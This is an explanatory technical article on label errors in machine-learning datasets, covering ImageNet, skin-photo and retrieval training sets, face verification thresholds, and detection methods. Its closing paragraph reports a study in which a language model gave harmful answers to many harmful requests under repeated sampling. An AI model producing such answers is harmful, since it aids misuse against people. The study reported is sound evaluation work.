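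The panel may have been somewhat generous to the networks. The review tool showed each panellist the network's answer and confidence, which could have made the answer seem more plausible. The researchers also acknowledge that they are not experts on dog breeds. The review started from images where the networks disagreed with the label, so the panel never saw images on which the networks agreed with a wrong label.

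To get a short list of real failures, Vasudevan and colleagues kept the major mistakes that at least three of four strong models made. They called the resulting 68 images ImageNet-M. A later model, not used to choose the images, classified 42 of them correctly. The list is short enough to check by hand, and the researchers tried to record every acceptable class for each image so that future models would not be marked wrong for a correct but unexpected answer.

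### Identical images with different labels

Vasudevan and colleagues also found that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images were exact copies of training images. Some had more than one copy, for a total of 831 training images. In every case, the training copy had a different label, so a network that remembered that label would misclassify the validation image.

These images make up 1.6% of the validation set. The large network got 57.5% of them wrong by the original labels, and these mistakes were about 9% of all its errors. The share was about 5% for ResNet-50, an older and much less accurate network. The first table shows the same pattern, with labelling problems taking up more of the list as the classifier improves.

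Many of the conflicting labels were defensible. Of the 331 training copies whose validation image had a full set of acceptable classes, 219 were labeled with one of those classes. When the researchers removed the copies from the training set and retrained ResNet-50, its accuracy on the duplicated images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found 29 more pairs of identical images in the validation set where the two copies have different labels. A classifier that gives one answer per image will be marked wrong on at least one image in every pair.

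### When auditors disagree

Correcting labels can also introduce errors. Kisel and colleagues collected the labels from earlier audits of ImageNet's validation set. More than one audit had reviewed about 57% of the images, and all the audits that reviewed an image agreed for only 33% of the whole set. Where they agreed, the original label was right for nearly 94% of the images. Each audit had its own interpretation of the classes and rules for doubtful cases.

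Kisel and colleagues then hired an expert to relabel four classes of small mammals that most people can't tell apart. The share of correct original labels was:

| Class | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|
| Mink | 68% |
| Weasel | 44% |
| Polecat | 32% |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% |

Only one of the 50 images labeled "black-footed ferret" in the ImageNet validation set showed a black-footed ferret, and 80% showed domestic ferrets, which have no ImageNet class. A classifier that identified these animals perfectly would be marked wrong on nearly every image in the class. This is one of four classes chosen because they looked bad, so it doesn't represent ImageNet in general.

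Some label errors come from the names of the classes. All 50 validation images of the class "canoe" show kayaks. Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model that picks the class whose written name best fits the image, and it scored 48% on this class. When they changed the name to "kayak", it scored 100%. The wrong name caused all 26 failures, which would otherwise have looked like a weakness on small boats.

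### Telling a hard input from a mislabelled one

Reviewing every suspect input is slow, so researchers have tried to separate mislabelled inputs from hard ones automatically. Many of their methods depend on how neural networks learn. In *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) explain that deep networks can eventually fit training data with random labels, but tend to fit correctly labelled examples first. A high loss early in training is therefore a sign of a wrong label, but that sign can disappear if the network trains long enough to memorise the label.

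The simplest rule splits the examples into two groups by loss and treats the low-loss group as clean. Some training methods then replace the suspect labels with the network's own predictions, which can make its mistakes permanent. Chen and colleagues examined one such method on CIFAR-10 after 90% of the labels had been scrambled, and found that many of its replacement labels were wrong throughout training. They reduce the problem by training two networks, each of which judges the labels for the other. A tester who automatically replaces every label that the classifier confidently disputes faces the same danger. In the example with a 2% error rate, this would fix 88 labels but also change 20 correct ones to match the classifier's mistakes, which would then disappear from the list.

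**Area under the margin.** A more careful rule, from *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss et al., 2020), uses the whole of training. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), it subtracts the highest score among the other classes from the score of the recorded class, then averages this margin over all epochs. A dog recorded as a bird gets a very negative average, because its resemblance to the correctly labelled dogs keeps raising its "dog" score.

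One way to set a cutoff for the average margin is to add "threshold samples", which are training examples given a deliberately false label. Any other example whose average margin is no higher than theirs is probably mislabelled.

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) records the probability that the model gives to each example's labeled class after every epoch, then uses the mean and standard deviation of that probability to divide the examples into three groups. Easy examples have a high mean and vary little, ambiguous ones vary a lot, and "hard-to-learn" ones have a low mean and vary little. In four datasets, the hard-to-learn group often corresponded to data errors.

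**Distance to neighbours.** Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, avoid learning from the labels. Their method, SelfClean, trains a network on the images alone to produce embeddings. For each image it finds the distance to the nearest image with the same label, m₌, and to the nearest with a different label, m≠, and computes

s = m≠² / (m₌² + m≠²).

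A low score suggests a label error. If an image labeled "cat" is 0.3 from the nearest other "cat" and 0.1 from the nearest "dog", its score is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.1. With the distances swapped, it would be 0.9. Gröger and colleagues estimate that checking the lowest-scoring images first reduces inspection effort by a factor of 5 to 50, depending on the type of problem and the method they compare it with.

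A wrong label also lowers the scores of correctly labelled neighbours, because it puts an image with a different label close to them. In the extreme case, exact copies have different labels. The distance m≠ is then zero, so both copies score zero (unless a copy with the same label also exists), even though many of the conflicting labels in ImageNet were acceptable.

**Reducible loss.** Mindermann and colleagues train a second, usually smaller model on held-out data, which the main model does not see. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), they rank each example by

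reducible loss = loss of the main model − loss of the held-out model.

The second term estimates how much loss would remain after the main model had learned everything it could from other examples. The estimate gets better as the held-out set grows, according to *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022). Here are some invented values:

| Input | Main model's loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
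|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hard but learnable | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Mislabelled | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Hard for both models | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

Ranking by loss puts the mislabelled input ahead of the learnable one, and ranking by reducible loss reverses the order. Reducible loss is the training loss minus the irreducible loss. The *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) workshop paper computes the irreducible loss once for every example before the main training starts. At each training step, it draws a large random batch and trains on the examples in it with the highest reducible loss.

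The method was built to speed up training, so testers should be careful with the last row of the table. If neither model has seen black cats, both have a high loss on them and the difference is small, so the ranking does not separate this real blind spot from noise.

A customer with black-box access can't use the deployed classifier's training history. They would have to train their own network on the labelled data and use its history to judge the labels, or use a method such as SelfClean that needs only the data.

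### A hard test on photographs of skin

Researchers often test these methods on data in which they have changed some labels at random, and random errors may be easier to find than the errors people make. The *CleanPatrick* benchmark (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) uses real errors. It starts with Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions in 114 classes, whose labels came from captions in online atlases. Crowd workers with medical knowledge saw each photograph with its diagnosis and judged whether the label was "clearly wrong". A statistical model then combined their votes, estimating each worker's skill and each image's difficulty.

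By this measure, 5,346 labels, or 32%, were wrong. The researchers scored several methods by how often they ranked a randomly chosen wrong label above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%. Confident learning scored 48.1%, and SelfClean, the best, scored 58.3%. Of the 100 images each method ranked most suspicious, at most 35 had wrong labels, compared with 32 for images drawn at random.

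That is far below the two-thirds or so we would expect if the classifier had a true error rate of 20% and its errors were unrelated to those in the labels. Either the models behind these rankings were much less accurate than that, or they had learned the captions' mistakes, or both.

The reference labels are also uncertain. Three dermatologists checked a sample of 400 images for label errors, and their majority agreed with the crowd on 67% of them. The dermatologists' agreement with each other was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, well below the 0.667 usually considered reliable. Mistakes in the reference pull every method's score towards 50%. The check also counts an image with a plausible but incorrect diagnosis as correctly labelled, so a method that flags it loses credit. Gröger and colleagues found that the order of the methods was stable despite the uncertainty. SelfClean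 also came first on CIFAR-10N, a set of everyday images with human labelling errors, but scored only 61.1%.

### Does a wrong label make the answer steady or unsteady?

Methods based on training history differ on what a mislabelled example looks like. For Pleiss's and Swayamdipta's groups, the typical sign is that the network stays wrong throughout training. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *D2ACE*, instead treat an answer that keeps flipping as a sign of noise and a steady error as a sign of real difficulty.

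D2ACE chooses training examples for multi-label classification, in which one input can have several labels at once, such as a photograph tagged both "dog" and "beach". It defines hardness as

hardness = loss × (1 − F),

where F is a running average of recent flips. After each epoch, F moves part of the way towards 1 if the answer has just changed and towards 0 if it hasn't. The table applies all three measures to the same invented inputs. There are two classes, and F moves halfway each time.

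| Input | Probability of the recorded class over five epochs | Mean | Standard deviation | Average margin | Final loss | D2ACE hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.7, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Steadily wrong | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Flipping | 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.8, 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.6 | 3.0 | 0.19 |

The two difficult inputs, one steadily wrong and one flipping, have the same final loss. The average margin marks the steadily wrong input as the more likely label error, and a training map would put it among the hard-to-learn examples. D2ACE scores it as sixteen times harder than the flipping input, which it treats as probable noise and discounts. A tester who used D2ACE's measure to clean a list of hard examples would therefore keep the inputs that the other two methods would remove.

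Neither side's evidence settles the matter. *Dataset Cartography* found the same pattern in four datasets, but says only that hard-to-learn examples "often" correspond to errors. The average margin rests on the hypothesis that, at any epoch, a mislabelled example has a lower expected margin than a correctly labelled one. The ten-dataset audit gives the label-error side some indirect support, since human checkers confirmed many wrong labels among examples for which a model confidently predicted a different label.

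Liu and colleagues cite two earlier papers for their view. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva and colleagues say a "forgetting event" occurs when the network misclassifies a training example it had previously classified correctly. The flipping input above has two such events, while the steadily wrong one has none because the network never learned it. So a mislabelled example will have many forgetting events only if the network learns its wrong label from time to time.

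The second paper, *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), measures which examples a network forgets after they are removed from its training data. Maini and colleagues train a network on one half of the data until it gets every example right, then continue training on the other half only. They prove that a simplified linear model forgets mislabelled examples much faster than rare ones and does not forget complex ones. This doesn't show that answers on mislabelled examples keep flipping while those examples are still in the training data.

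D2ACE's experiments measure accuracy. On 13 tabular datasets, it had the best average rank among eight methods for choosing examples. It also came first on two image datasets, though by as little as 0.06 percentage points on one of them. The method combines several ideas, and accuracy fell most when the part that uses correlations between labels was removed. No variant in the ablation study removes only the discount for flipping, and the main experiments don't use labels known to be wrong. The gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether flipping inputs are mislabelled. Early in training, D2ACE even favours inputs whose answers fluctuate, because it counts them as uncertain, and it emphasises hardness only later.

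Both patterns could occur at different stages of training. Early on, the network would consistently predict the true class of a mislabelled example. Later, as it began to memorise the wrong label, its prediction would flip back and forth before settling on that label. This is a conjecture, but it fits what Chen and colleagues report about the order in which networks learn.

A tester can check which pattern holds for their own data by deliberately mislabelling a few hundred inputs, retraining, and plotting how the model's answers on those inputs change during training. Each wrong label is best chosen from classes that people really confuse with the true one, because the model's answers may change differently for a ferret labelled "polecat" than for one labelled "teapot".

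### Wrong labels and ambiguous inputs

All of these methods look for labels that are wrong, but some inputs have no single right label. A disagreement between the classifier and the label means something different in each case:

| Case | Example from ImageNet | What the disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| One true class, and the label is another | a tiger recorded as a "tiger cat" | If the classifier says "tiger", it is right and the label needs correcting |
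| Several correct classes | a laptop, when "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes | The classifier is wrong only if its answer is outside the set of correct classes |
| Nobody can tell | a dark animal too far away to identify as a mink | Its answer can't be marked right or wrong, but its confidence can be too high |

The second case is common. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of ImageNet's validation images show objects from several classes. The third can be common in particular classes. Their expert judged 30% of the "mink" images ambiguous.

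To judge the third case, one can ask many people and compare the classifier's probabilities with the shares of their answers. Suppose 60% of people read a handwritten digit as a 3 and 40% as a 5. If pₖ is the share of people who choose class k and qₖ is the classifier's probability for it, the loss against all the answers is

−Σ pₖ ln qₖ.

If 60% of people label an image "3" and 40% label it "5", a classifier that gives 0.6 to "3" and 0.4 to "5" has a loss of 0.67, the lowest possible for that image. One that gives 0.99 to "3" and 0.01 to "5" has a loss of 1.85. If only the majority label is used, the losses are 0.51 and 0.01, so the overconfident classifier looks much better. If the one recorded label is "5", they become 0.92 and 4.6, and the image goes to the top of the overconfident classifier's list of worst errors. The classifier's mistake is its overconfidence, since most people would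 also answer "3".

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested the effect of including this disagreement in training. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human answers for each of 10,000 small photographs. Networks that learned only the majority label had a loss of 0.73 against people's answers, compared with 0.51 for networks that learned from all the answers. Accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 86.9%, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.0 percentage points to 1.9. Even the better networks' uncertainty was only a rough guide to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.39, so a low-confidence answer isn't enough to mark an image as ambiguous.

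Searching for label errors does not reliably find the ambiguous images either. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match those that people recognised. The researchers had hoped to use such flags where no human answers were available, but they advise caution in doing so.

Asking people directly is more reliable, and a few answers per image are enough to find the images people disagree on most. If 60% of people would call a digit a 3 and 40% a 5, five people will all give the same answer only about 9% of the time. If the split is 90% to 10%, five people will agree 59% of the time, so a panel of five would miss most of the mildly ambiguous images.

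## What do label errors do to a list of the most confusable pairs?

A person has to look at a photograph to label it "cat", but a pair usually gets the label "not matching" because nobody recorded a match. Two photographs filed under different names count as showing different people, and a passage that nobody marked as answering a question counts as not answering it. People check hardly any of these labels because there are so many pairs.

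A false negative pair is a pair that matches but is recorded as a non-match. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 photographs under 10,000 names, but 20 people have a second photograph under another name. Only 20 of the roughly 50 million pairs are false negatives, so a random sample would almost never include one. A good face matcher gives these 20 pairs very high scores, because each shows the same person twice. If it also gives scores that high to one in ten million true non-matches, the list of most confusable pairs will contain these 20 pairs and about five real confusions, so about 80% of it will be label errors.

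A single label error can also take up many places in a list of pairs when a collection has several photographs of each person. A photograph of Anna filed under "Beth" can form a false negative pair, wrongly labeled as two different people, with every other photograph of Anna. If there are 20 of those, the mistake can take up 20 places, compared with one in a list of single inputs.

### Passages that answer the question after all

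Retrieval models rank passages by how well they answer a query. Each training query comes with one or more passages marked as relevant and a set of hard negatives, which are unmarked passages that a search scored as similar to the query. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes why MS MARCO, a popular training set, has so many unmarked passages. Assessors saw a few passages from a basic search system and marked the relevant ones. The dataset doesn't record which passages they saw and rejected, so training treats everything unmarked as irrelevant.

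One of their examples is a question from the HotpotQA dataset about which park contains the Wild Beast and a 20-acre water park. The passages marked as relevant describe the Wild Beast roller coaster and Canada's Wonderland, the Ontario park where it stands. One of the hard negatives describes a water park in California and is correctly labeled. Another describes Splash Works, the 20-acre water park inside Canada's Wonderland. That passage helps answer the question, but training would push it away from the query.

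Thakur and colleagues searched for such passages in seven training sets with two language models from OpenAI:

1. GPT-4o-mini, the less expensive model, reads a query, its marked passages and up to 25 hard negatives, and flags any negative that looks relevant.
2. If it flags any, GPT-4o judges that query's negatives again, and its decision stands.

The first stage cost about $300 and the second about $3,000, although the second covered fewer queries.

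| Training set | Queries | Flagged by the first model | Confirmed by the second | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 391,965 | 326,301 | 67% |
| FiQA-2018 | 5,500 | 3,632 | 1,833 | 33% |
| NQ | 58,568 | 32,184 | 19,199 | 33% |
| FEVER | 29,096 | 7,764 | 3,577 | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 11,268 | 4,756 | 6% |
| SciDocsRR | 12,655 | 2,068 | 351 | 3% |

(They left out the seventh set, ArguAna, because it asks for counterarguments, which are hard to judge this way.)

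The 67% for MS MARCO conflicts with the paper's text. Both the published version and the first version, *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), put the share at up to 56% without explaining that figure, though both also give the counts above. The counts are probably right, because they match the text's statement that MS MARCO has 91.6% of all the confirmed queries.

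The 67% is the share of queries with at least one false negative, so the share of passages that are false negatives is much lower. Across the training sets, 58% of the queries confirmed to have false negatives had only one, and the average was about two. If MS MARCO follows that pattern, an average of about 1.4 of the 25 hard negatives for each query, or one in 18, are relevant.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

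Three people checked 670 pairs of a query and a hard negative, taken from queries with at least one confirmed false negative, without seeing the models' answers. Their agreement with the models, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.320 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.390 for GPT-4o. If the people and GPT-4o each called half of the pairs relevant, a kappa of 0.39 would mean that they agreed on about 70% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

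Thakur and colleagues say this supports the models' reliability. It does show that the second model is the better judge, but that model may disagree with people on nearly a third of the pairs, so it can give only a rough estimate of how many are mislabelled. The sample also leaves out queries with no confirmed false negative, so it doesn't show how many false negatives the judges missed.

When the researchers read some of the flagged passages themselves, they found four situations:

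- **The judge was wrong.** For a query asking which of *Latin Mass Magazine* and *Saveur* is a food magazine, it flagged a passage about *Food & Wine*.
- **The passage marked as relevant was wrong.** A query asks when the premier professional ice hockey league began. A marked passage gives 1997, the year one of its teams was established, and the flagged passage correctly gives 1917.
- **The query was too vague.** Many passages answer "name meaning yin and yang". This was common in MS MARCO.
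- **The passage was only partly relevant.** For a claim about the charities of Charles, then Prince of Wales, the judge flagged a passage on the former head of one of them.

Only some of these are label errors in the plain sense. Queries with more than seven confirmed false negatives, such as "what color is amber urine?", were removed because they were probably ambiguous.

### Remove the false negatives, or relabel them?

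Thakur and colleagues then tested three ways of repairing the training data: deleting every query that had a false negative, deleting only the false negatives, and relabeling them as relevant. They trained a small model, E5 (base), and a larger one, Qwen2.5-7B, on the repaired data and tested both on 16 datasets from the BEIR benchmark. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

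| Treatment | E5, all 16 datasets | E5, 7 unseen datasets | Qwen, all 16 | Qwen, 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.441 |
| Delete the query | 0.506 | 0.423 | not tested | not tested |
| Delete the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.433 |
| Relabel them as relevant | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 | 0.454 |

Relabelling did best for both models. E5 gained more on the seven datasets whose subject matter was not in the training data (0.020) than on all 16 (0.007), while Qwen gained about the same on both (0.013 and 0.014). Deleting the false negatives made almost no difference to the average over all 16. If they did harm mainly by pushing good passages away from the query, deleting them should have produced much of the gain from relabelling. Some of the benefit of relabelling therefore probably comes from the extra relevant passages it adds, since MS MARCO has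 an average of only 1.1 per query. Deleting whole queries removed about half of the training data but lowered the score by only 0.002.

E5's average gain is also spread unevenly across datasets. Relabelling improved its score on nine datasets, lowered it on six and left one unchanged. Its score on Robust04 rose from 0.442 to 0.497, which accounts for nearly half of the total gain.

Another approach, a rule by Moreira and colleagues, uses only the scores and drops any negative that scores above 95% of the marked passage's score. This removes some of the model's real confusions along with the label errors, as did the 0.7 cut-off that Wu and colleagues applied to their face pairs. The rule raised E5's score to 0.511, the same score as deleting the passages that GPT-4o confirmed.

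### Asking where the answer is

A newer method makes the judge point to its evidence. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, use an open model, Qwen3-32B, in two steps. First, it copies a passage's answer to the query word for word, or reports that there is none. Then it ranks the copied snippets by how directly they answer the query. Each hard negative gets one of three treatments:

- If its snippet ranks above the marked passage's snippet, it becomes a relevant passage.
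- If its snippet ranks below, it leaves the training data, because it may be partly relevant.
- If it has no snippet, it stays a negative.

Suppose passage A is marked relevant, B, C and D are hard negatives, and the ranking is B, A, C, with no snippet from D. The method relabels B, which ranks above A, as relevant. It drops C, which ranks below A, and keeps D as a negative. In a real case, the query asks for normal glaucoma numbers, and the marked passage gives a normal eye pressure of 12 to 21 millimetres of mercury. The method dropped two negatives that gave 10 to 21.

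Choi and colleagues raised E5's average score from 0.508 to 0.521, compared with 0.515 for Thakur's relabelling. Relabelling alone gave 0.511 and dropping alone gave 0.510, so most of the gain came from combining the two. Ranking whole passages instead of copied snippets gave 0.516. A second model, based on Mistral-7B, improved from 0.546 to 0.554.

The method depends heavily on its judge. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, the trained E5 scored 0.501, worse than with no repair. The smaller judge relabelled 3.1 of each query's ten negatives and dropped 3.9, while the larger one relabelled 1.6 and dropped 2.2. On 500 pairs that two people had checked, the smaller judge's agreement with them (kappa) was 0.312 and the larger judge's was 0.373. Agreement with people doesn't fully predict the effect on training. GPT-4o-mini's kappa was almost as low, at 0.320 on a different sample, yet relabelling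 by its judgments alone raised E5 to 0.514.

Even the larger Qwen judge relabelled about 16% of the negatives it was given, roughly three times the share I estimated above for MS MARCO.

The rule explains some of that, because it relabels a passage as relevant whenever its snippet ranks even slightly above the marked one. The rule also depends on the marked passage being correct. The instructions let the judge rank a snippet above the marked passage's snippet only if it gives the same answer. If 1997 were the marked answer to the ice hockey query, the method would drop the passage with the correct year instead of relabelling it.

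### How a few pairs set the threshold

In face verification, label errors can change the measured error rate of the whole system. A system that accepts a pair of photographs when their similarity score reaches a threshold t can fail in two ways:

- the **false match rate** (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs (different people) that score t or higher;
- the **false non-match rate** (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs (the same person) that score below t.

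Testers usually set the threshold to give a fixed false match rate, often one in a million, and report the false non-match rate at that threshold. With ten million impostor pairs, the threshold is the tenth-highest impostor score, so the ten highest-scoring of those pairs determine it.

Suppose the threshold is the tenth-highest score among ten million pairs labeled as different people, and the top ten scores run from 0.60 down to 0.45. If ten more pairs show one person filed under two names, and all score above 0.90, they take the top ten places and the threshold rises from 0.45 to above 0.90. Because of those ten wrong labels, the system now appears to reject most genuine pairs.

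In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) examined label errors in MS1MV3, a face dataset with 93,431 recorded identities. They took up to four photographs of each identity and scored every pair with a network they had trained on another dataset, WebFace42M. The highest score between photographs labelled as different people was 1.0000, because the same image appeared under two labels. They then merged identities whose similarity was above 0.70 and measured the false non-match rate again.

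| False match rate | FNMR with the recorded labels | FNMR after merging duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.38% | 1.24% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 72.11% | 3.61% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99.99% | 33.54% |

The jump between the first two rows is consistent with the number of duplicates. The photographs form about 69 billion pairs, so a false match rate of 10⁻⁶ allows about 69,000 false matches and a rate of 10⁻⁷ allows about 6,900. The merge linked 2,357 pairs of identities. At four photographs per identity, these give up to about 37,700 pairs of photographs, which is fewer than the 69,000 allowed at 10⁻⁶ but more than the 6,900 allowed at 10⁻⁷.

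Merging with too low a cut-off can also link A to B and B to C until many different people become one. Dai and colleagues checked for this by looking at the largest merged group, which had only seven identities. Merging also caps the remaining impostor scores at 0.70, so real look-alikes above that score disappear too. At 10⁻⁸ the new threshold was 0.6735, close to the cap, so the 33.54% is probably too low.

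### A better matcher can look worse

Dai and colleagues also built a test from 150,000 identities in WebFace42M, after removing people who seemed to be in MS1MV3. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained on MS1MV3 and the other on Glint360K, a larger collection.

| Training set | FNMR at 10⁻⁴ | FNMR at 10⁻⁶ | FNMR at 10⁻⁸ | Impostor pairs above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS1MV3 | 6.55% | 18.52% | 45.36% | 12 |
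| Glint360K | 4.29% | 23.79% | 91.86% | 533 |

The Glint360K network is better at the loosest setting and much worse at the strictest. The test has about 11 billion pairs of identities, so the threshold at 10⁻⁸ is roughly the 112th-highest score. The Glint360K network scores 533 pairs above 0.70, so its threshold must be above 0.70 too.

Dai and colleagues suggest that many of the 533 pairs are the same person under two labels, and that this network is accurate enough to recognise them. If so, some of its correct matches are being counted as errors. It may instead confuse different people more often. Its training set may also share people with the test set, which complicates the comparison. Inspecting the 533 pairs would settle most of this.

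### Blank images that match everyone

Some high-scoring pairs contain no face. Dai and colleagues checked whether people in IJB-C, a standard test of face verification, also appeared in WebFace42M. They compared up to eight photographs of each of 3,567 recorded subjects with one image for each of about two million training identities. To set the cut-off for a match, they ran the same search for 4,000 training images with each image's own entry hidden. Only 0.1% of these searches returned a score above 0.5208, so they used that value.

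The search flagged 510 subjects. One reviewer examined 100 of the matches and confirmed that 40 showed the same person and 18 did not. The reviewer could not judge the other 42 because the training image was a blank crop, a single colour or severely blurred. Of all 510 flags, 34.5% led to a training image with no discernible face, although such images make up about 3.3% of the training images. Thirty images accounted for 184 flags.

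Weighting the judged cases to represent all the flags gives a confirmation rate of 69.2%. The rate would be 50.7% if every unjudgeable match were wrong and 79.5% if every one were right. Most of the unjudgeable matches scored near the cut-off, and nearly all the higher-scoring matches could be judged. Raising the cut-off would therefore remove most of the unjudgeable matches, along with some real ones.

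### People the network has already seen

The study's main result concerns a separate problem, overlap between the training and test data. Dai and colleagues ran the same search on MS1MV3 and found that 88.6% of its identities appeared to be in WebFace42M, so their network had trained on most of the people in its test. They kept the same network but removed those people from the test and merged duplicates, which left 10,102 identities.

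| False match rate | FNMR on all identities | FNMR on unseen identities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 |

Duplicate labels raise the threshold and make a network look worse than it is. Including people from the training set has the opposite effect, because training pushes them apart and even the most similar of them get modest scores. At a false match rate of 10⁻⁶, the threshold was 0.3386 with everyone included and 0.5267 for unseen people. At a threshold of 0.3386, unseen people would have had a false non-match rate of 4.72%, about 3.4 times the rate for everyone, because their photographs were harder to match. The higher threshold multiplied their rate by a further factor of about 4.1.

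A list of confusable pairs drawn from people in the training set will have the same problem. Pairs that the network would have confused if it hadn't trained on them will rank low, so testers will underestimate how easily it can confuse two strangers.

As a control, Dai and colleagues drew 20 random sets of the same size as the unseen set. False non-match rates at 10⁻⁶ on these sets ranged from 1.24% to 1.87%, so the unseen set's smaller size doesn't explain the difference. The unseen people may still be harder for some other reason, such as worse photographs. All three networks had trained on WebFace42M or a related collection, and a network trained on neither group would have been a better control.

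Label errors may also have contributed. Merging removed 5.2% of the unseen identities but only 2.4% of the full set, so duplicates were about twice as common among unseen people. Any duplicates that scored just under 0.70 would have remained and raised the threshold. The 95% interval for the 19.14% is 15.8% to 23.8%, which doesn't account for either problem.

### Fifteen million comparisons that amount to 2.7 million

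The official IJB-C test has 15,638,932 impostor comparisons, so at a false match rate of 10⁻⁶ the threshold depends on about 16 of the highest-scoring pairs. These pairs are not independent, because all the comparisons draw on the same 3,531 people. If one person looks like many others, or is labeled as two different people, several of the 16 pairs may involve that person.

Dai and colleagues measured how much this matters. They drew new sets of subjects at random from the originals 1,000 times and recorded how much the false match rate varied. The effective number of comparisons is the number of independent ones that would give the same variation:

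effective number = p(1 − p) / variance of the measured rate,

where p is the false match rate. With 15.6 million independent comparisons and p = 10⁻⁶, the measured rate would typically vary by 0.25 × 10⁻⁶. A variation of 0.61 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to 2.7 million, which was their estimate.

| False match rate | Effective comparisons | Expected independent false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.21 million | 121 |
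| 10⁻⁵ | 1.54 million | 15 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.70 million | 2.7 |

One common rule of thumb requires at least 10 expected errors before a tester reports a rate, and another requires at least 30. IJB-C therefore supports results down to 10⁻⁵ by the first rule and 10⁻⁴ by the second, although researchers often publish results on it at 10⁻⁶. The estimate comes from one network, and its 95% interval at 10⁻⁶ runs from 1.78 to 3.92 million, so even the upper end gives fewer than four expected errors.

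The 16 most confusable pairs in IJB-C carry about as much information as three independent pairs. If two of them turn out to be duplicates of one person, the threshold could change considerably.

### Checking pairs, and starting from known differences

The reverse error, a non-matching pair recorded as matching, is easier to search for because far fewer pairs are recorded as matching. Varkarakis and Corcoran (2020), in *Dataset Cleaning*, looked for it in CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. They fine-tuned a face network on CelebA, measured the distance between every two photographs in each person's folder, and kept the 310 folders with the largest distances. In each of these folders, they then picked the photographs that appeared most often in distant pairs until every distant pair included at least one of them.

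If a folder has four photographs of one person and one of a stranger, the stranger's photograph is in all four distant pairs and each of the others is in only one, so a reviewer needs to look at only the stranger's photograph. Varkarakis and Corcoran also found folders with a few strangers, folders with two people and folders with no main person. They kept folders in which the photographs varied a great deal but all showed the same person. The network's distances could not separate these difficult photographs from misfiled ones, so people had to look at them.

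Non-matching pairs can also be built by starting with evidence that the two items differ. For *Doppelgangers*, Cai, Tung and colleagues (2023) needed pairs of building photographs that look alike but show different surfaces, such as the front and back of the Arc de Triomphe. They note that matching pairs are easy to find, but non-matching ones are much harder to find and label accurately. They used the categories in Wikimedia Commons, a public image library where volunteers had filed photographs under headings such as "North facade" and "South facade". They paired photographs from opposite sides of a building and kept the pairs in which a program found matching details, which ensured that the photographs looked alike.

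This gave 178,000 non-matching pairs among more than a million similar-looking ones. The labels depend on volunteers having filed the photographs correctly, but each one is based on a person's statement about which side the photograph shows. Only 58 of the 222 landmarks had natural pairs of this kind, so Cai and colleagues made more by flipping one of two photographs of the same surface left to right. The flipped image shows a mirror-image building, so the pair can't match. They used the flipped pairs for training and tested only on real ones.

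## Does a list of the worst inputs show how often the classifier fails?

The inputs on such a list are there because the classifier fails on them, or nearly does, so the list can't give the failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose 1% of the inputs a classifier receives are hard, and it gets 20% of those wrong and 0.1% of the rest wrong. Its true failure rate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.299%,

or about 3 in 1,000. A test made only of hard inputs gives 20%, which is 67 times too high. It also hides a third of the failures, because ordinary inputs are so numerous that they account for 0.099 of the 0.299 points.

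The length of the list doesn't show how often the classifier fails either, because it depends on how long somebody searched. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several language models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, without randomness. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

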